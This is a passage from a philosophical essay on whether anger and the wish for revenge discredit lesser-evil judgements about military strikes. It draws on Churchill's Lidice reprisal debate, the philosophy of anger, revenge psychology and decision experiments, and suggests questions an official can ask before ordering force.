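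The ministers asked most of the questions that a lesser-evil judgement requires. Cripps, the Lord Privy Seal, asked whether the report of the massacre was accurate, and others asked whether the reprisal would work, how the enemy would respond and what else the bombers could be doing. Whatever the law of reprisals then allowed, nobody is recorded as saying that the German villagers had done nothing wrong. The closest remarks are Attlee's about frightfulness and the answer that Sir Edward Grey, then Foreign Secretary, had given Churchill in 1914, that Germany had more aircraft and a reprisal would put Britain "on the same plane morally". Brook was writing in shorthand and may have left something out. But when Leo Amery, the Secretary of State for India, asked why they should bomb a village when they could bomb "a quiet residential town", the only reply in the notes was that the operational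 argument against it was very strong.

On 18 June 1942, according to Hansard (1942), an MP asked Attlee to threaten Germany with the destruction of a town or village for every innocent person the Nazis murdered. Attlee answered that there would not be enough German villages, and that the air force would go where it could be most effective. His argument was about efficiency, and it also favoured the bombing of cities. Two weeks earlier, the British government had sent a thousand bombers to Cologne and destroyed 13,000 homes.

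## Does an angry origin discredit a judgement?

Churchill told his colleagues that his "instinct" favoured bombing three German villages. Even if that instinct was anger about Lidice, the anger alone would not discredit the proposal, because angry people are sometimes right. The ministers who opposed him raised practical matters, such as bombers and moonlight, rather than his state of mind.

When someone tries to undermine a belief by explaining where it came from, philosophers call this a debunking argument. Applied to the defence minister and her missile strike, it goes like this:

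1. Anger or a wish for revenge produced her judgement that the strike is the lesser evil.
2. Anger and the wish for revenge do not track whether an act is the lesser evil.
3. Nobody should rely on a judgement that comes from a process like that.
4. So she should suspend the judgement until she or someone else has reached it by a better route.

A process tracks a fact if it would have given a different result had the fact been different. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees does not track the temperature, even when it happens to be 20 degrees outside. Someone who discovers that it is stuck has learned nothing about the temperature and has to measure it some other way. Similarly, the debunking argument can show that the minister should suspend her judgement, but not that the strike is wrong.

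It is hard to be sure that anger produced a particular official's judgement, since she may have both a grievance and good evidence. If she would have approved the strike just as readily when calm, her judgement did not depend on her anger. The argument doesn't require certainty, though, because a judgement that probably depended on anger isn't worth relying on either.

### What anger can reveal

Anger tracks some moral facts. Srinivasan (2017), in *The Aptness of Anger*, compares it with disappointment. Someone disappointed by a friend's betrayal wishes it had not happened, whereas someone angry about it sees it as something that ought not to have happened. For Srinivasan, anger is therefore apt only if there was a real moral violation and the angry person knows about it, is angry because of it, and is angry in proportion to it. Lifelong fury at someone for lying about liking one's cooking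 fails the last condition. Fakhoury (2021), in *Oppositional Anger*, disputes that a person's own reason for anger must match the fact that justifies it.

The minister's anger about forty murders easily meets the first three conditions. Srinivasan would say that a colleague who felt no anger would be missing something, even if he held all the correct moral beliefs and always did his duty. She compares apt anger to the appreciation of beauty, which has value beyond the knowledge that something is beautiful. She also cites the poet Audre Lorde and several feminist philosophers, who argue that anger helped women see their oppression more clearly. If they are right, a calm observer can miss a wrong that an angry one notices.

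Srinivasan also argues that a bigot who says a black man is angry only because he is a thug is treating "why is he angry?" as a question about causes, when it should be a question about reasons. She thinks people make a similar mistake when they tell victims of injustice to calm down because anger won't help them. Her main example is a 1965 debate at Cambridge, where James Baldwin described what white Americans had done to black Americans. William F. Buckley Jr. did not deny it, but warned that dwelling on it would do black Americans no good. A debunker who looks only for the cause of the minister's verdict could likewise overlook a good argument for it.

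But Srinivasan is mainly defending people with little power, and the minister has an air force. Srinivasan also says that defending apt anger need not mean defending angry violence, which may violate a moral prohibition on needless physical harm. Even if the minister's anger is apt, she still has to find out whether the harm to the families would be needless.

The philosopher Myisha Cherry, another defender of anger, says that angry people have a responsibility to make sure they are right about what happened. In an interview with Robinson (2024), *A Philosopher Explains Why It's Rational to Be Angry*, she discusses the crowd that stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Many of them believed the election had been stolen, and their anger would have made sense if that had been true. When Robinson raised the attacks of October 7 and the war in Gaza, Cherry said that this responsibility becomes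 harder to meet when there are opposing sides, and that she did not have the answer.

Cherry defends what she calls Lordean rage, a kind of anger at racism that aims to change beliefs and policies. But in Ober (2021), *Anger as an appropriate power source for social justice*, she says this anger becomes morally inappropriate when people direct it at scapegoats or want to eliminate the other side instead of unjust laws, practices or attitudes. By that standard, the minister's anger would become inappropriate if it spread from the bombers to their neighbours.

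Silva, in *Review of Myisha Cherry’s ‘The Case for Rage’*, is sympathetic to the book but doubts that asking angry people for more evidence will overcome confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. She suggests that people whose anger meets a lot of resistance may only become more convinced they are right. Bertram (2019) adds in *Haters gonna hate* that judging whether anger is apt requires an independent theory of morality. Anger can draw people's attention to a wrong, but they need something else to confirm that it was one.

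All of this concerns whether someone did wrong. A lesser-evil judgement also depends on what a response will achieve, and anger is a much poorer guide to that. The minister would be equally angry about the forty deaths whether the missile had a 10 or a 90 per cent chance of preventing the next attack, so her anger does not depend on e. It also does not depend on how many people live upstairs or whether the police could make an arrest. It has some connection with q, because people who have bombed one station may well bomb another, but a calm minister would have the same evidence.

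Srinivasan considers a similar objection from Glen Pettigrove, who reviews studies of how anger affects judgement. He concludes that someone angry about work is more likely to go home and kick the cat, and more likely to believe that the cat deserves it. She replies that anger's overall effect on knowledge is still an open question, and that people may not be obliged to give up apt anger to weigh evidence more neutrally. That is plausible for someone bearing witness to an injustice, but much less so for an official about to kill ten people based on her estimates.

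### Revenge as an evolved deterrent

The wish for revenge might seem a better guide to the future than anger is, because it may have evolved to prevent harm. *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness* (McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak, 2013) describes this theory in terms of how much weight one person gives to another's welfare. If a man cares half as much about his neighbour's welfare as about his own, he will accept up to two units of harm to her for each unit he gains. An attack that does her great harm for a small gain shows that he gives her welfare very little weight. By retaliating, she teaches him and anyone watching that such attacks do the attacker more harm than good. McCullough and colleagues argue that natural selection favoured the desire for revenge because it deterred attacks in this way.

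They cite experiments showing that the threat of retaliation changes behaviour. In one from 1977, students could give what they believed were electric shocks to someone who had harshly criticised their essays. The students chose weaker shocks if they expected to change places with him afterwards. In another type of experiment, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money with a stranger. Proposers offer about 40 per cent on average if the stranger can reject the offer and leave both of them with nothing, but about 28 per cent if the stranger has no say.

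These results support the idea that retaliation deters, but not necessarily the idea that humans have a specialised system for it. The journal published 27 commentaries alongside the article, some of them critical. One argued that revenge and forgiveness could have useful effects without each being a separate adaptation. Another view is that payback motives are simpler and much older than McCullough and colleagues suppose.

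Even if their theory is right, it gives the minister little reason to trust her desire for revenge. They say that a system that evolved in small groups can misfire in modern life, for example when a driver retaliates against a stranger he will never meet again. They also take no position on whether it evolved for conflicts between groups, like the one the minister faces.

A more basic problem is that the system would favour what is good for the avenger, which need not be the lesser evil. On this theory, natural selection favoured revenge because it benefited avengers and their relatives and allies. A revenge system that worked perfectly need not give any weight to the deaths of the families upstairs, unless their relatives might retaliate. It might even favour killing innocent people, since McCullough and colleagues point out that one way to deter an aggressor is to harm someone he depends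 on.

The existence of a threat also does not show that revenge is the right response to it. *To Blame or to Forgive?*, a paper on criminal justice, observes that vengeance and forgiveness both respond to exploitation and can both reduce the risk of more. Vengeance deters exploitation by punishing it, while forgiveness preserves a relationship that the offender has reason to value. Forgiveness is not a realistic response to a group that is building a bomb, but a missile strike and an arrest could both reduce the threat, so the threat alone does not show that the missile is the right choice.

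McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017), in *‘Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It’*, also think that revenge evolved as a deterrent. They argue that people seek revenge because it feels good, not because they expect it to deter anyone, and that this pleasure distorts their assessment of costs and benefits. This distortion is a reason to distrust the desire for revenge, but it also makes the threat of revenge credible. A country that has already suffered a nuclear attack cannot save itself by launching its own missiles, so a purely rational enemy might expect it not to retaliate. The enemy holds back because he expects the survivors to want revenge whatever the consequences.

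So a readiness to take revenge may be useful even when the revenge itself is not. Suppose that a reputation for massive reprisals reduces the number of bombings a country suffers in a decade from six to two, and that each bombing kills 40 people. The reputation saves 160 lives. If the country answers each of the two remaining bombings with a reprisal that kills 50 bystanders, the policy kills 100 bystanders in total, so it passes the lesser-evil test at k = 1 but not at k = 2.

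After a bombing, a minister considering one of these reprisals can count as its benefit only the lives it would save by keeping up the reputation, not all 160, and she needs evidence of how many that is. The philosopher Gregory Kavka argued in 1978 that it can be right to intend to retaliate, because the intention deters, but wrong to actually retaliate. Governments can also overestimate what a fearsome reputation will achieve. Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to believe that he was too angry to control and might use nuclear weapons, but McDermott and colleagues note that this did not appear to work.

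### Being right and being entitled to think so

Even if anger is a poor guide to the lesser evil, inferring from this that the strike is wrong would be what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea for benzene's ring structure from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are an unreliable source of chemical theories, but later evidence confirmed that benzene is a ring.

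Some philosophers go further and say that a person's motive does not directly affect whether an act is permissible. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines a pilot who has orders to bomb a munitions factory near a children's hospital and asks whether he may do it. She thinks it would be very odd to reply that it depends on what he would intend as he dropped the bombs. T. M. Scanlon takes a similar view in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), where he distinguishes the question of what someone may do from the question of whether she decided well. On this view, a strike that meets the lesser-evil conditions is permissible even if the minister orders it out of hatred, although she deserves criticism for how she decided.

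Rodin disagrees. He thinks the gangster who unknowingly saved an innocent man had no justification for shooting his rival. Even Scanlon allows that a motive can matter indirectly, as a sign of what someone will do next. For example, a minister who wants the families to suffer may not call off the missile if a school bus stops outside the house.

Before the strike, the minister can't check whether it meets the conditions. She has only her own estimates and must decide how far to trust them. Philosophers use "higher-order evidence" to mean evidence about how well a person is reasoning, rather than about the question she is trying to answer. In a standard example, a pilot calculates that he has enough fuel to reach a distant airfield, then notices that he is flying at an altitude where lack of oxygen often impairs people's arithmetic without their feeling any different. His altitude isn't evidence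 about whether he has enough fuel, but it would make relying on his calculation reckless.

Suppose the pilot's calculation was correct. David Christensen argues that he must still lose confidence in it, even though his reasoning was flawless. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues that someone in this position may still have knowledge but is unreasonable to keep the belief, because ignoring such warnings is a bad habit. On either view, the pilot can be right about the fuel and still deserve criticism for acting on his calculation. The same is true of an angry minister whose strike turns out to be the lesser evil.

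The comparison with lack of oxygen is useful because people can find the effect of anger just as hard to notice in themselves, as Ask and Pina's students seem to have done. But researchers know much more about how altitude affects arithmetic than about how integral anger affects forecasts. The minister therefore has less reason than the pilot to distrust her own judgement, and less still to distrust estimates that someone else supplied before the bombing.

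### Distortions towards doing nothing

A supporter of the strike can use the debunking argument against its opponents. An official might refuse to approve the strike because he is squeamish about killing or feels guilty about an earlier strike that went wrong. Neither feeling is a reliable guide to which option is the lesser evil. Liu and Ditto also found that people who disapprove of a policy tend to expect it to fail. Fear can lead an official to favour the strike if he is afraid of the next bomb, or to favour waiting if he is afraid of being blamed for killing the families. An official may also be calm because he is indifferent, and Cherry considers indifference an irrational response to injustice.

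An invented example shows how the two kinds of bias compare. Suppose that 30 per cent of the strikes proposed to a cabinet really are the lesser evil, and that three ministers judge them with different error rates:

| Minister | Approves strikes that are the lesser evil | Approves strikes that are not | Chance that a strike she approves is the lesser evil | Chance that a strike she refuses is the lesser evil |
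|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
| Angry | 90% | 70% | 36% | 13% |
| Squeamish | 30% | 5% | 72% | 24% |

Out of 100 proposals, 30 are the lesser evil and 70 are not. The angry minister approves 27 of the 30 and 49 of the 70, so 27 of her 76 approvals, or about 36 per cent, are correct. Her approval is therefore very weak evidence, since it raises the chance that a proposal is the lesser evil only from 30 to 36 per cent. The squeamish minister's refusal is not much better, since it lowers the chance only to 24 per cent. Both ministers' decisions are more informative when they go against their inclinations. For example, if the squeamish minister approves a strike, the chance that it is the lesser evil is 72 per cent.

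Nobody knows how often angry or squeamish people judge wrongly, and the rates would vary from person to person. But unless squeamish people are more accurate than angry ones, a cabinet has no reason to treat a refusal as more rational just because the person refusing seems calm.

The two mistakes still differ in an important way. A lesser-evil justification is an exception to a prohibition on killing, so if the cabinet can't establish that the exception applies, the prohibition stands. This gives the families some protection when everyone's judgement is suspect. The protection depends on the prohibition, not on calm people having better judgement. A strict consequentialist, who regards a death from inaction as just as bad as a death from a missile, would not accept that difference.

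Suspending judgement can also lead to deaths. On the estimates from the first example, the strike would save an expected 30 people. If the attack is equally likely to come on any of the next ten days, and the strike would be just as effective tomorrow, waiting a day reduces the expected number saved by three. That delay may be justified if it avoids killing ten bystanders by mistake, but the expected loss grows with each day of waiting. If the bomb will go off in an hour, the minister may have to order the strike based on a judgement she has good reason to distrust, or refuse based on one that is no more reliable.

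### Desert without disguise

A retributivist can deny that the minister has to defend the strike by its results. If wrongdoers deserve to suffer, that is a real reason to harm them, and a person who wants retribution is responding to it. The minister could then give that reason openly, without disguising it as a prediction about what the strike will achieve. Levy similarly defends vengeance in criminal justice, arguing that vengeful reactions to harmful crimes show how deeply people value the victims.

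In *Revenge Wars*, Eran (2025) applies this idea to war. After large, deadly attacks, many people want military revenge, and critics often attribute this to ignorance, depravity or the heat of the moment. Eran suggests, more charitably, that these people may support a "retributive revenge war", which aims to inflict deserved harm on an enemy but is waged without the authority to punish. He revises McMahan's account of just cause and argues that such a war could be just in principle, provided that deserved harm can be good regardless of its consequences.

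Martha Nussbaum denies that payback achieves anything worthwhile. As Srinivasan summarises her argument, the avenger either falsely believes that revenge will undo the harm or wants to lower the offender's status relative to her own, which is morally suspect. Killing the bombers will not bring back the forty passengers. *Political Rage and the Value of Valuing* (2023) similarly describes sceptics as charging that payback reflects distorted priorities or irrational beliefs about how to make things better after a wrong.

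A retributivist can reply that she believes neither of these things. She wants the punishment because it is deserved, not because she expects it to undo the harm. Srinivasan replies that anger need not involve a wish for revenge. Someone whose friend has betrayed her may want the friend to recognise the pain she has caused, without wanting to break her leg. If the minister wants recognition, a missile is a very poor way to get it, because the people it kills can no longer recognise the pain they caused.

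Other critics challenge the belief in desert itself. Joshua Greene, a philosopher and psychologist, argues that people have retributive feelings because punishing wrongdoers was useful to their ancestors. He thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if these feelings also matched an independent truth about what wrongdoers deserve. Caruso, in *Morality is motivated by getting revenge*, similarly argues that the urge to strike back creates a psychological need to believe in desert. He adds that nobody has the kind of free will that would make them deserve to suffer. This second argument doesn't depend on where the belief came from, so it would still threaten retributivism if Greene were wrong about evolution.

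Greene's argument may also threaten the consequentialism he prefers because, as Guy Kahane has pointed out, evolution probably also explains why people think that pain is bad. An openly retributive judgement is also harder to debunk than a forecast. Observers can find out whether an angry person was right to predict that a bomb would go off, but they have no comparable way to check whether someone's sense of desert is accurate. In the Princeton experiments, the students' sentences closely followed the offender's motive and the seriousness of the crime, and a retributivist would say that their feelings were responding to the right things.

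Yet the retributivist's answer does little to justify the minister's strike. Eran himself concludes that an all-out revenge war is very unlikely to be just, chiefly because it would be disproportionate. He thinks a targeted revenge attack might be proportionate and justified on certain retributivist assumptions, if it were very unlikely to escalate. That might justify killing the paralysed man who planned the station bombing if he were alone, but it is much harder to see how it could justify striking a house with families upstairs.

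Theorists also disagree about who may punish. Koons (2026), in *The Justice of Punitive Wars*, argues against most recent just war theorists that punishment is a just cause for war, but only for treaty organisations. The minister's government would not qualify on its own. She also cannot easily strengthen a defensive argument by appealing to what an attacker deserves. McMahan (2011), in *Duty, Obedience, Desert, and Proportionality in War*, denies that this is relevant to whether one may harm him in self-defence, though the attacker's liability still matters.

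### When people approve of biased belief

The debunking argument assumes that people should base their beliefs on evidence, and most people say they agree. In a survey cited in Cusimano and Lombrozo's *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* (2020), 78 per cent of participants endorsed statements of this kind, for example that it was important to them to justify their beliefs with rational arguments and evidence. The paper's own studies suggest that people make exceptions to this standard.

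The researchers asked people what someone ought to believe in everyday situations where the evidence conflicted with a moral obligation. For example, the evidence might suggest that a friend has committed a crime, while loyalty favours believing that he is innocent. Across three studies, participants often treated the moral consideration as a legitimate reason for belief. They required less evidence for a morally beneficial belief than for a morally risky one. Sometimes they even recommended a belief that they thought the evidence did not support, because it was morally better to believe it.

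This could make motivated reasoning harder to correct in wartime. People who think the minister owes loyalty to the forty dead may approve of her for believing the worst about the people in the house, and may regard a colleague who asks for better evidence as disloyal. But the same standards could protect the families. A belief that leads to the killing of ten innocent people is extremely risky morally, so on this view she should need more evidence for it than usual. The studies were not about war or anger, so it isn't clear which consideration people would give more weight.

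The timing of a belief may matter too. Cusimano and Lombrozo describe a 2015 study by Tenney, Logg and Moore, in which participants thought that someone should be overly optimistic after choosing what to do, when optimism would help her do it, but not while she was still deciding. This is sensible advice for someone training for a marathon, but more dangerous for a cabinet that has approved a strike and could still call it off.

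People may also approve of the anger itself. Shen, Anderson and Pizarro (2025), in *People judge third-party anger as a signal of moral character*, told 192 Americans about people who had seen someone treat another person unfairly, for instance by pushing in front of them in a queue. None of the observers said anything, but some reported feeling very angry and others not angry at all. Participants thought the angry observers were better people, and participants in a later study also trusted them more. The effect was much weaker when the angry person was the victim.

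A politician who wants to seem decent after a bombing therefore has some incentive to show anger. Anger may not be necessary, because further studies found that people thought just as well of an observer who felt sympathy or simply recognised that the act was wrong. But they expected the angry observer to do more about the act than the one who only recognised that it was wrong.

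## Questions a decision-maker can ask before acting

A minister who suspects that anger has affected her judgement about a military strike can test this before ordering it. She can imagine that one fact about the strike were different and ask whether she would still want it. Researchers used this method in many of the experiments on punishment and torture, changing one fact of a case to see whether people's verdicts changed.

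An invented case can illustrate this because we can fix the motives in advance. Suppose two ministers support the missile strike on the bomb-makers' house. The chance of a second bomb is 50 per cent, the chance that the strike prevents it is 40 per cent and the likely death toll is 150, so the strike would save an expected 30 lives. Analysts expect it to save another 15 by deterring other groups, because the government will announce that it killed the bomb-makers and why. Four bomb-makers live on the ground floor and ten neighbours live upstairs. Both ministers say that a strike must save more than four lives for each bystander it kills (k = 4), and for simplicity neither counts the bomb-makers, who are liable. The strike narrowly passes this test, since it would save an expected 45 lives and needs to save more than 40.

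The interior minister wants only to prevent bombings. The defence minister wants that too, but she also wants to avenge the forty people who died at the station, and without that wish she would have rejected the strike. Here are their answers to five questions:

| Question | Defence minister | Interior minister |
|---|---|---|
| If the same threat came from an accident or a blameless source, would I accept the same harm to bystanders? | No, half as much | Yes |
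| If a milder option worked equally well, would I be relieved or disappointed? | Disappointed | Relieved |
| Would I still do it if the enemy never learned who did it or why? | Yes | No |
| What probabilities am I assuming, and what finding would change my mind? | Names a finding, but changes her figures when it arrives | Names a finding and changes his mind when it arrives |
| Would I call this a crime if it were done to my side? | Yes | No |

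### A threat that is nobody's fault

The question about a blameless threat can reveal anger that has spread from the guilty to the people near them. Suppose a storm has cracked a gas tank beside the station, and there is a 50 per cent chance that it will explode and kill 150 people. Engineers could burn off the gas, but the fire would kill ten people in the flats next door, and there is no time to evacuate them. Deterrence doesn't apply to a gas tank, so to keep the expected benefit at 45 lives, suppose that burning off the gas has a 60 per cent chance of preventing the explosion.

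The defence minister says she would accept five deaths in the flats at most. That implies nine lives saved for each death, but she approved the strike at four and a half. The bystanders are equally innocent in both cases, yet she gives less weight to those who live above bomb-makers. She might reply that the bomb-makers share the blame for any deaths upstairs because they chose to work underneath families. That may be true, but it doesn't make the families' deaths a smaller loss.

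The interior minister would accept ten bystander deaths in either case, but a careless version of the question would make him look vengeful. Suppose an adviser replaces the four bomb-makers with four maintenance workers inside the gas tank. The fire would now kill fourteen innocent people, which would require more than 56 lives saved, so the minister refuses. The adviser replies that the strike would also kill fourteen people and concludes that the minister wants revenge. That conclusion is wrong, because the minister treats the bomb-makers differently on the grounds that they are liable. The same objection complicated the experiments on torture. The comparison works only if it counts just the harm to bystanders.

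### Relief or disappointment

Now suppose the police could seize the bomb on its way to the station and arrest all four men. Assume this has the same chance of success and the same deterrent effect as the strike, and that the men will certainly spend the rest of their lives in prison. The strike is now a dominated option, meaning it is worse than the arrests in at least one respect and better in none. The interior minister is relieved. The defence minister is disappointed, although the arrests would achieve everything she says she wants. She must therefore want something else as well, and in her case we would be correct to conclude from the question that it is revenge.

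An official asked to imagine that the police could arrest the bomb-makers, making the strike unnecessary, might be disappointed without wanting revenge. He might doubt that a court would convict them, even if the question tells him to assume it would, or he might have argued for the strike all week and dislike losing. Relief can mislead too, since a vengeful person may be glad that the neighbours will live but sorry that the bomb-makers will. It is better to ask how he feels about the neighbours and the bomb-makers separately. Someone whose only reason for killing the bomb-makers is their liability has no reason to regret their survival, because liability gives no reason to kill people whom the police can stop by arresting them.

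To answer this question, people also have to predict how revenge will feel, and they seem to be poor at that. Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert (2008), in *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge*, had students play an investment game with three computer-simulated players. One urged everyone to invest for the group's benefit and then stopped investing herself. She finished with $5.59, while the students averaged $2.51. Fifteen of the students could then pay to reduce her winnings, and 14 did.

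| Group (15 students each) | Mood, from 1 (worst) to 7 (best) |
|---|---|
| Could punish her | 3.52 |
| Had no chance to punish her | 4.79 |
| Imagined punishing her and predicted their mood | 4.53 |

The students who could punish her were in a worse mood than those who could not, yet every one of them believed they would have felt worse without the chance. Ten minutes later, they were also thinking about her more (4.3 out of 7, compared with 2.7). Carlsmith and colleagues suggest that people who can't punish an offender may decide that the offence was trivial and move on, while punishing keeps it on their minds. In a later experiment with 75 students, those who could punish also felt worse than those who could not (3.74 compared with 4.58). Those who only watched another player punish averaged 4.33. Students who predicted these moods did not expect punishing to feel different from watching.

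In both experiments, the gap between those who could punish and those who could not was large, at more than one standard deviation, but the groups were very small. The students who could not punish were also never told that punishment was possible. A minister who calls off a strike, however, knows she could have ordered it, and this might bother her for years.

Other writers are less sure that revenge disappoints. McCullough (2015), in *What Does Revenge Want?*, thinks revenge can be as exhilarating as winning the Super Bowl when it reaches its target. In-Mind's *On the dark and bright sides to vengeance* argues that revenge may reduce aggressive thoughts and behaviour, although it probably makes people feel worse.

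The defence minister's answer is useful even if she predicts her feelings badly. If she expects an arrest to disappoint her, she wants something an arrest would not provide, whether or not she would enjoy getting it. The disappointment might also be milder and pass sooner than she expects. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) lists overestimating the intensity and duration of feelings among the known forecasting errors. If she argues for the strike partly on the grounds that it will bring the bereaved some peace, the students' experience is a reason to doubt that it will.

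### A strike that looks like an accident

A decision-maker can ask whether they would still want the strike if the air force could make the explosion look like the bomb-makers' own mistake, so that nobody would suspect a government. The question can reveal a wish for the enemy to know that the attack is revenge. In the Zurich experiment, punishers spent more when the selfish player would find out about the punishment.

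The interior minister would not order a secret strike. Without an announcement, the strike would deter nobody and save only the original 30 lives, fewer than the 40 he requires, so treating his refusal as a sign that he wants the enemy to feel punished would be another false alarm. The defence minister would order the strike anyway, although it fails by her own standard too. Here, as in Zurich, willingness to act in secret is the suspicious answer. An official therefore has to compare the answer with the figures before drawing any conclusion from it.

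A decision-maker can also ask who needs to know why the bomb-makers were killed. Other groups must learn the reason if the killing is to deter them, but the bomb-makers don't need to, since they can't plan another attack once they are dead. An official who wants them to understand the reason before they die wants more than deterrence.

An appeal to deterrence can itself be a rationalization. In *Shooting From the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer (2025) argue that the urge to deter usually comes from intuition, and that people often mistake their intuitions for well-considered beliefs. In their survey of 1,615 Americans, people who trusted their hunches were more likely to agree that the United States has to show resolve or others will exploit it. This belief was unrelated to how much people enjoyed hard thinking.

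Rathbun and colleagues also analysed 142 million words of American diplomatic documents from the Cold War. They found that words such as "deter" and "credible" were more closely associated with words such as "feel" and "instinct" than with words such as "study" and "calculate". This is weaker evidence, because diplomats may write "we feel" about a position they have studied for months.

The interior minister's answer is believable because analysts had estimated the deterrent effect before anyone asked him about secrecy. An official who thinks of deterrence only after hearing the question deserves less trust.

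### Figures written down in advance

The question about probabilities can expose a verdict that doesn't depend on the forecasts offered for it. Before the cabinet meets, the interior minister works out what would make him withdraw his support, changing one figure at a time:

- The chance of a second bomb falls below about 42 per cent.
- The strike's chance of preventing it falls below about 33 per cent.
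- There are twelve or more people upstairs.

The next morning, a surveillance team reports that two grandparents have come to stay. With twelve neighbours, the limit requires the strike to save more than 48 lives. It would save only 45, so he withdraws his support. The defence minister had agreed to the same limit, but she now raises the estimate of lives saved through deterrence from 15 to 20, which brings the total to 50. Nothing in the report concerned deterrence, and she changed the estimate because she still wanted the strike.

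People can also revise their figures for good reasons. If the surveillance team had also reported a delivery of detonators, the interior minister could reasonably have raised his estimate of the threat. A revision is suspicious when no new evidence supports it and it lets the person keep their conclusion. Writing the figures down makes such changes easier to notice, but it doesn't make the original figures accurate. If the defence minister is angry when she writes them, they may already be too favourable to the strike.

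Telling a decision-maker to be objective may not help much. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) describes two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Encouraging participants to consider the opposite possibility, through instructions or through materials that made it more noticeable, reduced bias more than asking people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

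Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found a similar benefit among experts in a real-world setting. People's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, an effect known as anchoring. Experts who listed arguments against the number were less influenced by it.

The defence minister could use the technique on each of her figures. She could ask what she would expect to see if the fertiliser were for an allotment, or how much she would trust the informant if he had said the house was empty. She should also list reasons 50 per cent might be the wrong starting point. A colleague who dislikes the strike should list reasons it might work. The experiments studied ordinary errors of judgement, though, and someone who is furious may find it harder to take the opposite possibility seriously.

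### Changing places

The US Army's 1992 interrogation manual encouraged interrogators to consider whether they would think a technique unlawful if an enemy used it on an American prisoner. The ministers can apply the same test to the strike by imagining that a foreign government, with equally good intelligence and no better option, has bombed a house in their own capital, killing four people who were making a bomb and ten of their neighbours.

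The defence minister says that this would be a crime. That is inconsistent with approving her own strike, but we can't tell from her answer which verdict is wrong. She may be too lenient towards her own air force or too harsh on the foreign one. A double standard can also come from loyalty, without any wish for revenge, as it may have among the conservatives who judged American military actions more leniently than Iraqi ones.

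An official might also call the foreign strike a crime because he pictures the victims as innocent compatriots and forgets that four of them were making a bomb. The question can also fail to reveal real cruelty. An interrogator who is proud of having endured sleep deprivation in training may sincerely say that inflicting it on his own side would be no crime.

A more demanding way to change places is to imagine being any of the people affected. In 1971, the philosopher John Rawls proposed that people should choose the principles of a just society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would be in it. *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) turned this idea into an exercise. Some participants imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six people in the footbridge case, which gave them a five in six chance of surviving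 if someone pushed the man and a one in six chance otherwise. They then judged the ordinary version of the case, and were more likely to approve of pushing him than people who had not done the exercise.

To test whether impartiality caused this, the researchers gave 735 people a dilemma about a driverless car that could save nine pedestrians by killing its passenger. Some participants first imagined having an equal chance of being each of the ten people. Others imagined a nine-in-ten chance of being the passenger, which requires similar arithmetic but isn't impartial. People who had imagined equal chances were more willing to sacrifice the passenger.

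The exercise can also reduce self-serving bias. In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (2021), Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked 414 Americans whether a doctor could give the last ventilator to a 25-year-old instead of a 65-year-old who had arrived moments earlier. Older participants tended to oppose this, but those who had first imagined an even chance of being either patient tended to favour it. The researchers repeated the study with 1,276 people and again found a shift towards saving the younger patient.

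The effect may last for a while after the exercise. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023), participants chose a principle for distributing help in a game, some without knowing their position. Later, some learned that a different principle would benefit them more. In three of the five studies, those who had chosen without knowing their position were more likely to keep their original principle, with odds 3.3 to 8.6 times as high. The other two studies found no significant difference.

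But the veil of ignorance does not necessarily protect bystanders. The strike affects 160 people: the 150 potential victims and the ten neighbours. The expected number of deaths is 75 without the strike and 55 with it. Someone who is equally likely to be any of these people therefore has a 47 per cent chance of dying without the strike and a 34 per cent chance with it. They would choose the strike even if it deterred nobody else, although the standard both ministers use would then forbid it.

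Behind the veil, a strike is acceptable whenever it saves more people than it kills, which amounts to setting k at 1. The exercise would correct a minister who counts the neighbours' lives at half weight, but it also removes the extra protection a moral line gives them. An official who uses it to check her anger may therefore become more willing to kill the neighbours.

### When to ask

Anger may affect how a minister answers these questions, so it could help to wait. The best-known evidence comes from the ultimatum game, a bargaining experiment in which a player can reject an offer and leave both sides with nothing. Someone who rejects a low offer gives up money to punish the proposer.

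Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, had 168 students play the ultimatum game with 10 euros. When responders answered immediately, nobody accepted an offer of 1 euro and 16 per cent accepted 2 euros. When they spent about ten minutes on a questionnaire first, 66 per cent accepted 1 euro and 75 per cent accepted 2 euros. The effect is large for such a short delay, but each condition had only 42 responders, and fewer still received low offers.

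*Cooling-Off in Negotiations* (Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz, 2008; journal version 2015) found a much smaller effect in an internet experiment with 1,250 participants. Responders gave an answer and could change it 24 hours later. Some pairs divided cash, and others divided tickets for a lottery with six prizes of 500 euros.

| What the players were dividing | Rejected 2 out of 10 at first | Rejected it after 24 hours |
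|---|---|---|
| Lottery tickets | 27.7% | 20.5% |
| Cash | 42.6% | 39.4% |

Oechssler and colleagues conclude that cooling off works when the stakes seem high. That would be encouraging for decisions about war, but the difference between their lottery and cash conditions depends on very few people. The number rejecting the offer fell by eight out of 112 with lottery tickets and by three out of 94 with cash.

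These responders had already answered before the delay, whereas Grimm and Mengel's students had not. People like to be consistent, which might explain why a 24-hour delay had less effect than a ten-minute one. If so, the defence minister should wait before she tells the cabinet what she wants, rather than after.

Some people noticed that their motives had changed. One participant in the lottery condition wrote, "The initial rejection resulted from my desire to pay player A back." Waiting made people less willing to punish, but that doesn't show that it made their judgement more accurate. The responders also had a selfish reason to relent, because they earned money by doing so, whereas the minister earns nothing by calling off the strike.

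A much shorter pause may have some effect on decisions about force. Rathbun and colleagues asked 1,253 American adults to imagine being president while a hostile country massed troops on a smaller neighbour's border. Some had to choose between air strikes and diplomacy within 15 seconds, while others had to consider the pros and cons for at least 30 seconds. The estimated probability of choosing air strikes was 28 per cent for the hurried participants and 21 per cent for the others, an odds ratio of 1.48.

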